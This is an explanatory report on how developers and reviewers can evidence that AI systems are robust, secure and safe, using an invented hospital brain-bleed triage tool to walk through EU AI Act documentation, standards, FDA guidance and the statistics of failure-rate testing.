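# Evidence that AI systems are robust, secure and safe: testing, resilience, monitoring and incident response

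## What it means to show that an AI system is robust, secure and safe

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is robust if it keeps performing acceptably when its inputs, surroundings or components differ from what its builders expected. It is secure if it resists people who try to corrupt it, mislead it, steal from it or misuse it. It is safe if the risk of harm to people, property or the environment stays acceptably low. To show that a system has these properties, rather than just claim it, the developer has to let someone outside the team examine the evidence, look for weaknesses in it and decide whether to rely on the system.

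An invented hospital tool illustrates the definitions. In an emergency department, one radiologist reads all the scans, roughly in order of arrival. The tool scores each head scan as it arrives for how likely it is to show bleeding in or around the brain, and moves the scan to the front of the queue if the score passes a fixed threshold. The tool makes no diagnosis, and the radiologist still reads every scan. The tool can miss a bleed, leaving the scan to wait its ordinary turn, which may be too long, or raise a false alarm, which delays patients who needed attention sooner.

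The company that develops and sells the tool is its provider, and the hospital is its deployer. The provider also states the tool's operating conditions, which are the users, inputs, places and circumstances it intends the tool for. Here they are adult emergency patients, CT head scans without contrast dye, a list of scanner models, and a radiologist who reads every scan whether or not the tool flagged it.

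### Three properties that come apart

An AI system can be robust, secure or safe without having the other two properties. Suppose a tool flags suspected bleeds on scans and moves those scans up the radiologist's queue. If it finds bleeds equally well on every scanner and on blurred images, it is robust. It may still accept commands from any computer on the hospital network, and its false alarms, though no more frequent than the provider promised, may delay a patient with a torn aorta when the queue is already too long. If the tool has signed updates and a server that no outsider can reach, it is secure, but it may miss most bleeds the week after the hospital buys a new scanner, while staff who have come to trust the queue leave unflagged scans until the end of the shift. Even a fragile, unprotected version is safe in a quiet clinic where the radiologist reads every scan within five minutes,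 because nobody is harmed if a prankster or a faulty scanner scrambles the order.

The clinic's safety depends on the radiologist far more than on the tool. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, argues in *Communications of the ACM* that safety is always a property of the whole system, never of the software alone. Her simplest example is a gun, which is equally reliable when fired in an empty desert or a crowded mall but safe only in the desert. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. A provider therefore cannot supply safety as a feature of the hospital tool. It can only supply evidence about the tool under stated operating conditions, and somebody has to check that the hospital matches them.

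The distinction between safety and security is less settled. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, base it on intent, using "safety" for protection from unintended harm and "security" for protection from deliberate attack. Their examples are a self-driving car that is safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system that protects its data well but harms patients through built-in bias. They explain why the two need different evidence. A sender can compute a short number, called a checksum, from a message's contents and attach it, and the receiver can recompute it to detect corruption by a noisy line. The checksum doesn't protect against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new one, so the sender then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a hospital that tests a system on a thousand noisy scans learns almost nothing about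 how it handles scans that someone has altered on purpose.

Under a definition based on intent, a hijacked car that kills a pedestrian awkwardly counts as a security problem first. It seems better to define safety by the harm, whatever the cause, so that such a case counts as both a safety and a security problem. Lin and colleagues themselves accept that a security breach can cause a safety failure and that a safety flaw can give an attacker an opening. Remedies can also conflict, as when training a model heavily against attacks lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

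Official usage is inconsistent too. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US standards agency NIST expects a robust system also to limit harm to people in unanticipated settings, so its meaning of robustness includes some aspects of safety. Readers should therefore check what a provider means by "robustness".

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "robust, secure and safe" comes from principle 1.4 of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries, adopted in 2019. The Recommendation was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment. Forty-seven jurisdictions had endorsed it by the time the OECD published *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the 2024 revision.

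Under principle 1.4, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions, and should pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks. Whether a system meets the principle depends largely on the word "unreasonable", which the principle does not define. The OECD's commentary, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, refers to consumer-protection law for what counts as unreasonable and leaves governments to determine how far such law applies to AI. It also defines robustness broadly to include withstanding digital attacks, so the concept overlapped with security from the start.

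The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. It also moved the text on risk management and traceability (keeping records of data, processes and decisions) to principle 1.5, on accountability. Principle 1.4 now contains the goal but not the record-keeping that would let anyone check it.

The principle covers the entire life cycle, which the OECD defines as running from planning and design through data collection, model building, testing, deployment, operation and monitoring to retirement, often with returns to earlier phases. A good test result for the hospital tool on the day of release therefore covers only one phase. The hospital also needs to know how the tool performs in its third year and what happens to the queue when someone switches the tool off. Binding duties come from national and regional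 law, such as the EU's AI Act, and Giardini, Jenzer and Pagnacco (2024) describe the rules that put principle 1.4 into practice as a patchwork.

### Who asks, and what they decide

People use evidence that an AI system is robust, secure and safe to make different decisions. A regulator decides whether a product may enter the market and stay there. A certifier decides whether to endorse what Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, describes as a judgement that a system is adequately safe or secure for a given application in a given environment. A buyer decides whether to purchase and on what terms. Inside an organisation, an auditor decides whether colleagues followed the organisation's rules and what they must fix. The organisation's responsible senior people make what Boban (2025) calls the "go/no-go" decision in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework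 for the UK public sector.

The same evidence will not serve every audience. The regulator of the hospital tool cares about every hospital that might buy it, while a buyer cares about one hospital with its own scanners and patients, for which an excellent average across twenty other sites may be irrelevant. Providers have their own motives. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) expected that companies able to sell software with a warranty would gain a large marketing advantage, and that manufacturers who assemble parts from many suppliers would eventually need certified components.

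### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

Rushby distinguishes between claims, evidence and arguments, which product literature tends to conflate. A claim is what the provider wants others to believe. Evidence supports the claim, and an argument links the two and makes the assumptions explicit.

Suppose the provider claims that the tool flags at least 90 per cent of brain bleeds among this hospital's adult emergency patients. Its evidence is a test on stored scans from another city, in which the tool flagged 94 per cent. To get from the test to the claim, the provider has to argue that the patients there resemble the patients here, that the radiologists who labelled the test scans got them right, that the hospital will receive the same version with the same threshold, and that the test was large enough for 94 per cent not to be luck. A reviewer can accept the 94 per cent in full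 and still reject the claim. (An assurance case is a written argument of this kind, set out so that an independent reader can attack it.)

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, proposes a record in which each entry holds an attribute, a value, the credibility of that value and its provenance. This keeps a target from being mistaken for a result. For the hospital tool, one entry would give 90 per cent as a requirement, another would give 94 per cent as a measurement from the other city, and a third would give a local radiologist's opinion, with lower credibility.

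### Tests of the product, records of the process

Product evidence comes from examining the system itself, for instance by running it on scans and counting the errors. Process evidence concerns how people built and maintain the system, such as who labelled the data, who reviewed the design and who may change the model. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" only for the combination of the two.

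Wassyng and colleagues argue for evidence about the product itself by comparing standards for baby walkers and pacemakers. Under an American standard for baby walkers, testers measured the force needed to tip a walker that had stopped against an obstacle, and the turning force needed to tip it when a child leaned over the side. Regulators of a pacemaker relied instead on generic standards for how companies should develop software, which Wassyng and colleagues understandably found strange. Rushby summed up the attitude behind such process standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried", and he saw little evidence that more prescribed effort made software safer.

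But the baby walker also shows that product tests cover only the risks someone thought to test for. The two tipping tests could not have shown whether a baby would roll down a staircase. Canada eventually banned baby walkers altogether, having concluded that they were a bad idea however well made.

Test results also apply only to the thing tested, so process evidence is indispensable. Despite his criticism, Rushby grants that without some process nobody can be sure that a particular version of the code passed a particular set of tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), in which outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published safety argument for one of its models, argues that without controlled changes and repeated testing, results for one version of an AI system guarantee nothing about the next. The reviewers add that test scores cannot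 show whether the testing apparatus itself works, or whether the company will keep up its oversight as commercial pressure grows.

The standard example is from 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In Shaw's paraphrase of the company's first analysis, CrowdStrike had validated its code in February and had released only data the night before. The February tests may have been sound, but they did not cover the new data.

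### Why learned systems are harder to vouch for

It is hard to show that even conventional software is safe. Leveson cites an estimate of 10<sup>40</sup> possible states for one aircraft collision-avoidance system, far more than anyone could test. She also traces virtually all software-related accidents to bad requirements, which tests against those requirements cannot reveal. Still, a conventional program consists of rules that people write and can read. A learned system instead acquires its behaviour in training, when an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples.

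As a result, nobody has a complete specification to test against. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, a claim can be a list (these versions, these key sizes) that the tester works through. *SoK* (2026), a study of how such evaluations fail, points out that a learned component has no such list, because its behaviour is a function and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them. The study leaves open what a requirement for a classifier should assert. No engineer can write down which patterns of grey on a scan indicate a brain bleed. The provider of the hospital tool has only scans labelled by radiologists, who sometimes disagree.

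The labelled scans therefore take the place of a specification, and the tool inherits any gaps in them. If the training set included few patients with old surgical clips in their skulls, the tool may perform poorly on such patients, and inspecting its code will not reveal the problem.

Outputs can vary as well. A text generator usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The hospital tool's weights are frozen, so it gives an identical scan the same score every time, but it may score a slightly blurred copy quite differently. Providers also update models often. Boban advises public bodies to retest after every change, including new data and changes to the surrounding software. This is sound advice, but following it is expensive.

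The error rate of such a system depends on both the system and the cases it receives. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns against borrowing the methods engineers use for hardware. A bearing wears out at a more or less random time, but software fails systematically, which means that the same conditions cause the same failure until somebody changes the design. If the hospital tool always misses thin bleeds along the inside of the skull, chance affects its miss rate only through which patients happen to arrive. The rate will be higher in a town where many elderly people fall than in a town where few do.

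Experts disagree about how much to rely on such numbers. Shaw holds that because generative AI is statistical, assurances about its results can only be probabilistic. Leveson would not base confidence in safety on probabilities at all, because in virtually every accident she studied, a risk assessment had shown that the accident would not happen. Her sample consists of accidents, so it leaves out the systems whose assessments proved right. Her explanation is more persuasive than the tally. She argues that those assessments mostly added up the failures of separate parts and missed the accidents in which every part worked but the combination did harm. A measured miss rate can be good evidence for a narrow claim about the hospital tool in stated conditions, but it is not evidence about the patient with the torn aorta.

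A reviewer of the tool can draw on several kinds of evidence. The documents that the law or a standard requires describe what the provider built, for whom, and which risks it accepted. Statistical theory lets her work out how many scans a test needs to support a claimed miss rate. Performance tests before release show how often the tool is right on the cases expected in normal use, and tests under changed conditions show how much of that accuracy remains with a new scanner or another town's patients. Red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the tool as an adversary would, shows what an ill-intentioned person could make it do. Monitoring shows whether it still works in this hospital, this month. Public records of recalls, injuries and crashes show what has already gone wrong with similar products elsewhere. When something goes wrong in her own hospital, investigators look for the cause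 and for ways to prevent it from happening again.

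## What developers must document before release

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" system must assemble a file of evidence before selling it or putting it into service. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under the product laws in the Act's Annex I and already needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also count as high-risk if it serves one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III, such as scoring loan applicants, selecting job candidates or identifying people by their faces.

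The hospital tool is a medical device, so it falls under Annex I. It may also fall under Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, because reordering the scan queue in an emergency department is very similar to triage.

### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these duties and has been in force since 27 July 2026. As published in the Official Journal, it applies the high-risk rules to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. The article that sets these dates has no rule for a system that falls under both annexes. A cautious provider of the hospital tool would work to the earlier date, and the hospital should ask which date the provider has chosen and why.

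If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A hospital that buys a scan-sorting tool in autumn 2027 may therefore receive one without AI Act documentation. Medical device law will still require documentation, but a buyer who also wants the AI Act documentation should require it in the contract.

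The duties could also shrink for medical devices. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may then limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act.

### Risk management

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the system's risks, estimate them for intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable.

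The provider should record these risks in a risk management file. For the hospital tool, the file should have separate entries for thin bleeds that the tool misses, false alarms that delay the patient with a torn aorta, and staff who stop hurrying over unflagged scans. Each entry needs an estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is, an account of what the provider did about it, and a reason for accepting the remaining risk. Under Article 9, the provider should first remove as much of the risk through design as is technically feasible, then add controls, and supply information and training for the rest. A reviewer can check whether the provider kept to that order. For example, a warning in the manual about thin bleeds is a weak remedy if training the tool on more scans of thin bleeds would have reduced the misses.

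Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If a hospital leaves one exhausted radiologist in charge of the night queue, the risk this creates may not appear in the provider's file. Leveson's argument about whole systems implies that the hospital needs its own risk assessment.

Article 9 requires providers to test before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the test plan and the result, and compare their dates. Suppose the plan required the tool to flag at least 90 per cent of bleeds, and it flagged 94 per cent in the test. If the revision history shows that someone set the threshold after seeing the result, it is worthless as a test, because anyone can choose a threshold that a known result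 passes.

### The technical file and the logs

Article 11 obliges the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the intended purpose, the version, and how it relates to earlier versions;
- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them;
- where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it;
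- test logs and test reports, with dates and the signatures of those responsible;
- known limits, including accuracy for particular groups of people;
- an explanation of why the chosen performance metrics suit the system;
- the risk management file, a record of changes, and the plan for monitoring after release.

The list of required documentation in Annex IV is good, but it has gaps. A reviewer who doubts that a result from another city applies to this hospital can use it to find out whose scans the provider used, who labelled them and which version of the system it tested. The provider must also describe its labelling procedure, but it doesn't have to report how often the radiologists who labelled the scans disagreed with each other, so the reviewer has to ask for that.

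Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may give the same information in a simplified form that the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept.

The hospital has no automatic right to see the technical file, which providers write for authorities and assessors. As a deployer, it gets the instructions for use under Article 13. These must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect, along with foreseeable circumstances that could change them, such as a new scanner model. A buyer who wants the underlying test reports should negotiate for them before signing.

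Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risky situations, monitor the systems and notice substantial changes to them. The Act specifies minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides what is relevant to log.

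As evidence of what the system logs, developers can provide a description of the log format and a sample of real entries. For the hospital tool, a sensible entry would record when the scan arrived, the scanner model, the software version, the score, the threshold, and when the radiologist opened the scan. A reviewer can check the log by picking a scan that waited two hours and trying to work out why from the log alone. The reviewer won't be able to do this if the log has the score but not the software version or the threshold.

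### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses robust, secure and safe AI most directly, but its wording is loose. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which is a different standard from an appropriate level. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) aim to connect the article's legal terms with the vocabulary of machine-learning research.

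The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions. The choice of metric matters because overall accuracy can rank a useless tool above a useful one. If a hospital scans 10,000 heads a year and 200 of them show a bleed, a tool that never flags anything is right about 9,800 scans, so it is 98 per cent accurate. A tool that catches 180 of the bleeds and wrongly flags a tenth of the healthy scans is right about 9,000, so it is 90 per cent accurate. A reviewer should therefore refuse a bare accuracy figure and ask separately for the share of bleeds caught and the share of healthy scans flagged.

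The evidence for robustness is test results under changed conditions, such as blurred images or an unfamiliar scanner, and a demonstration of what happens when the tool fails. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. The provider could demonstrate this by cutting the tool's network connection during a trial and recording whether the queue falls back to order of arrival or stops. Article 15 also has a rule about systems that keep learning after release and may use their own biased outputs as input. The hospital tool's weights are frozen, so the provider can address this rule by stating that the tool does not learn after release.

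For cybersecurity, the provider needs reports of tests against deliberate attacks, including inputs designed to fool the model and attempts to corrupt its training data. The Omnibus added a rule that deems products to satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they fall under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meet its conditions. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so the hospital tool cannot rely on this rule.

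### Quality management

Article 17 requires the provider to have written policies and procedures for, among other things, design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting, record-keeping and assigning responsibility. This documentation is process evidence and has the limits that Rushby identified.

A quality manual on its own proves little. A reviewer can learn more from the design review, test approval and change record for one recent release. It may help to choose a release that changed only data or settings, like the update that caused the CrowdStrike crash, and to ask who approved the release and after what test.

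Many companies already hold certificates under ISO 9001, a general quality standard, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Neither standard is enough to meet the Act's requirement for a quality system. The European Commission explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match that system. In its slides, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compares the two standards with Article 17 item by item and finds nothing in either on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities.

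The Act lets smaller providers scale their quality system to their size, as long as they still meet the required level of protection. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules they already have under financial law.

### When the provider may assess itself

Conformity assessment, under Article 43, means checking the file against the requirements. For most Annex III systems, the provider does this itself. It reviews its own quality system and technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model can put it to work before anyone outside the bank has read the evidence, although authorities can demand the file later.

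Biometric systems are an exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications for the technical requirements. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the job.

Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added to it. For medical software like the hospital tool, this generally means assessment by a notified body. Under the amended Article 43, that body can examine the training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, and obtain access to the model as a last resort. Notified bodies that already work under product law have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. That is about six months before the duties for Annex I products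 begin, so providers will probably face queues.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. When a product includes AI, they may do so only if they also follow standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. The amended article adds that the presence of AI alone should not force a manufacturer to use an outside assessor, which is slightly at odds with that condition.

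### Presumption of conformity, and the missing standards

Harmonised standards matter because they can create a presumption of conformity. Once the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof from the provider to public authorities, which have to disprove compliance. The presumption extends only to requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof", according to the Commission's formal request for the standards.

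The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for the AI standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When the Parliament's research service updated the timeline in October 2026, the Commission had cited one standard and the others were still in development.

The one cited standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, dates the citation to 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Of the items on the reviewer's list, the standard helps only with Article 17. It creates no presumption that a system is accurate, robust or secure. It also does not open the self-assessment route for biometric systems, because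 that route depends on standards for the technical requirements.

Several draft standards have reached enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on them. The drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) went out for enquiry in May 2026. Anyone can already buy the cybersecurity draft, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282* (2026). Following a draft does not give developers a presumption of conformity, though it may well be sensible engineering.

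Work on a robustness standard is further behind, and the public records are confusing. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, listed Part 2 of prEN 18229 as "Accuracy and robustness". By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's quality portal, had logging as Part 1, "Transparency" as Part 2, human oversight as Part 3 and no part on robustness. A later DIN entry for Part 2 keeps the old title but has an abstract about transparency.

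On 4 August 2026, work began on separate DIN projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5). The robustness entry lists no draft, so nobody outside the committee can yet read what the European robustness standard will require. A provider who cites "prEN 18229-2" as its robustness standard is citing a document on a different subject. The mistake would be understandable, because the robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, predates the Omnibus and refers readers to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness.

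In late November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho also pressed the Commission to make the drafting of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What other regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what a submission for a device with AI should contain. Much of this overlaps with an Annex IV file: descriptions of the device, its users, the data and the model, a risk assessment, test results, cybersecurity, labelling and a plan for monitoring performance. But the FDA is more specific about results, asking for separate figures for relevant groups of patients and for performance estimates with confidence intervals, which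 show how much chance could have affected the figure. It also asks for evidence that users can operate the device safely. The provider of the hospital tool would have to show that radiologists understand what a flag means and, most importantly, how to interpret a scan that the tool has not flagged.

FDA guidance consists of recommendations, even in final form. The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices is even more preliminary, since discussion papers invite comments and do not require developers to file anything.

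The most capable general-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so a threshold tied to one purpose makes little sense for them. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a signatory whose model poses "systemic risk" instead sends the Commission's AI Office a model report around the time of release. The report describes the model, the risks that the developer examined, the evaluations and the safeguards. It must also justify the decision to go ahead by explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin the developer allowed and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. Every provider should have to state those conditions. Signing the code brings no presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models.

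| | AI Act technical file | FDA submission (2025 draft) | Code of practice model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk systems | Medical devices with AI | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Outside reader | Notified body, or none before release for most Annex III systems | FDA reviewers | The Commission's AI Office |
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Recommendations | Voluntary, in support of binding duties |
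| Distinctive evidence | Signed test reports, reasons for the choice of metrics | Confidence intervals, results by patient group, user testing | Reasons for release, safety margin, conditions that would undo them |
| Who sets the pass mark | The provider | The provider proposes and the FDA judges | The developer, in its own safety framework |

In 2026, the Financial Stability Board, through which national authorities coordinate their oversight of the financial system, issued draft practices for how financial firms use AI. The Board cannot bind firms, so only national regulators could give the practices legal force. For a European bank's credit-scoring model, the binding documentation requirements are still those in the AI Act.

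### How much is enough?

Critics complain that these rules specify what a provider must show but seldom how good the result must be, and this is true of the AI Act. Articles 9 and 15 set no tolerable miss rate, and the planned standards may not set one either. The abstract of the accuracy part, StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, and it is hard to see how one number could suit both brain scans and loan applications.

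Defenders reply that thresholds have to depend on use, and the hospital tool supports their point. If it catches 90 per cent of 200 bleeds a year, the other 20 patients wait their ordinary turn. This hardly matters in a clinic where the wait is five minutes, but some of those patients may die in a hospital where it is three hours. No single percentage set in law could be right for both. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) likewise argues that robustness depends on what should stay stable, against which disturbances and in what environment. But it also finds that the planned standards are general and do not yet offer the range of technical options that the Commission's request called for. It proposes standards in several layers to account for context.

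The right performance threshold depends on how a system will be used, so somebody has to derive it from that use, but the EU AI Act doesn't clearly require anyone to document how they did so. A provider whose tool caught 84 per cent of bleeds in informal trials could set a threshold of 80 per cent, record it before the formal test and pass. It would have defined the threshold in advance, as Article 9 requires, and explained its choice of metric, as Annex IV requires, but it would have based the threshold on what the tool could do rather than on what patients need. A notified body might object that such a threshold doesn't suit the tool's purpose, but where providers assess themselves, nobody outside the company checks the threshold before release.

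Most AI medical devices reach the US market after their developers show that they are at least as safe and effective as a similar device already on sale. This gives reviewers a definite comparison and avoids arguments over absolute numbers, but if the first device is mediocre, later ones may only have to match it.

A reviewer in Europe can still ask for the missing derivation. For the hospital tool, the provider could write it in one page, starting from how long an unflagged patient waits, estimating the harm from that wait, and working back to the share of bleeds the tool must catch. The reviewer should also ask how many bleeds the provider tested. The Act calls for probabilistic thresholds but prescribes no sample size, so a provider whose tool caught nine of ten bleeds could report a 90 per cent detection rate.

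## How many tests a claim about failure rates requires

A tool that caught nine of ten bleeds in a test may miss far more than one in ten overall. A tool that misses 39 per cent of all bleeds would still catch at least nine in about one of every twenty such tests. The failure rate a provider can claim therefore depends on how many cases it tested, and the calculation is simplest when the tool makes no mistakes.

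### No failures in n tests

Let p be the tool's true miss rate, meaning the share of bleeds it would miss over a very long run. If the test cases are independent of each other and come from real use, the tool has a chance of 1 − p of catching any one bleed and a chance of (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> of catching n in a row. To find the highest miss rate that is still credible after a clean run, we set that chance to 5 per cent:

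(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate, is about 3/n.

If the hospital tool catches all 300 bleeds in a test, the provider can claim that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent. To claim that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 bleeds without a miss. A hospital that sees 200 bleeds a year would take 150 years to collect them. Healthy scans don't count towards this total because they contain no bleeds to miss.

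The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of lying below the bound. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, for which the figure at 95 per cent is 3.7. A reviewer comparing two reports should therefore check which version each one used.

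The same arithmetic applies to language models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a developer needs 299 prompts without a harmful answer to support a harm rate below 1 per cent, and about 2,995 to support one below 0.1 per cent. AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it supports a bound of 0.57 per cent at best. Such a result hardly helps to distinguish between models with lower harm rates. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 about 59 per cent of the time, and one that does so once in 2,000 would pass about 77 per cent of the time.

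### When a failure turns up

If the tool misses one bleed, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one miss as well as the chance of none, and the required number of tests rises by more than half.

| Misses in the test | Upper bound on the miss rate | Bleeds needed to claim under 1% | Bleeds needed to claim under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | about 47,000 |
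| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | about 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 773 | about 78,000 |

The provider has to choose a row before the test. Suppose it plans for 299 bleeds, sees one miss and then decides to continue to 473. A tool that misses exactly 1 per cent of bleeds now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.5 per cent. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the test plan allowed an extension.

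A test that allows no misses can also fail good tools. A tool that misses 0.5 per cent of bleeds, half the permitted rate, would fail the 299-bleed test 78 per cent of the time. A provider confident in its product should plan a larger test that allows a few misses.

Ordinary claims need far fewer test cases than extreme ones. For example, a test in which the tool caught 94 per cent of bleeds might be used to support the claim that it catches at least 90 per cent. If the test had 100 bleeds, a tool that catches exactly 90 per cent would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time, so the result could easily be luck. With 200 bleeds, the chance falls to about 3 per cent, which is low enough for the test to support the claim.

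### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016), which works out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

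That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. That would take the same fleet around 500 years. Kalra and Paddock also point out that the human rate changes over time, and has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

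The difficulty arises because deaths are rare, and it mostly disappears for more common events. The fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries, 77 per 100 million miles, by driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, which would take about two months. But a low injury rate is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car might avoid most minor collisions and still handle a rare, fatal situation badly. Driverless fleets have since accumulated crash records, but from cars that were already on public roads.

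### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Engineers of critical software met this problem decades earlier. Aviation rules called for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the demand is not absurd.

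They then showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the system runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is one half. For an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without failure, which takes about 114,000 years. Debugging doesn't remove the need for such long tests, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less.

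Butler and Finelli (1991) at NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and published a journal version in 1993. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take more than a million years of testing on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

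They also examined a popular way around the problem: having three teams write the same program and letting the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together in about three runs in a trillion. But independence is an assumption, and checking it would require measuring joint failures at rates too low to measure. Programmers also tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. A hospital that bought a second bleed detector as a backup would face this problem, since a thin bleed is likely to be hard for both to detect.

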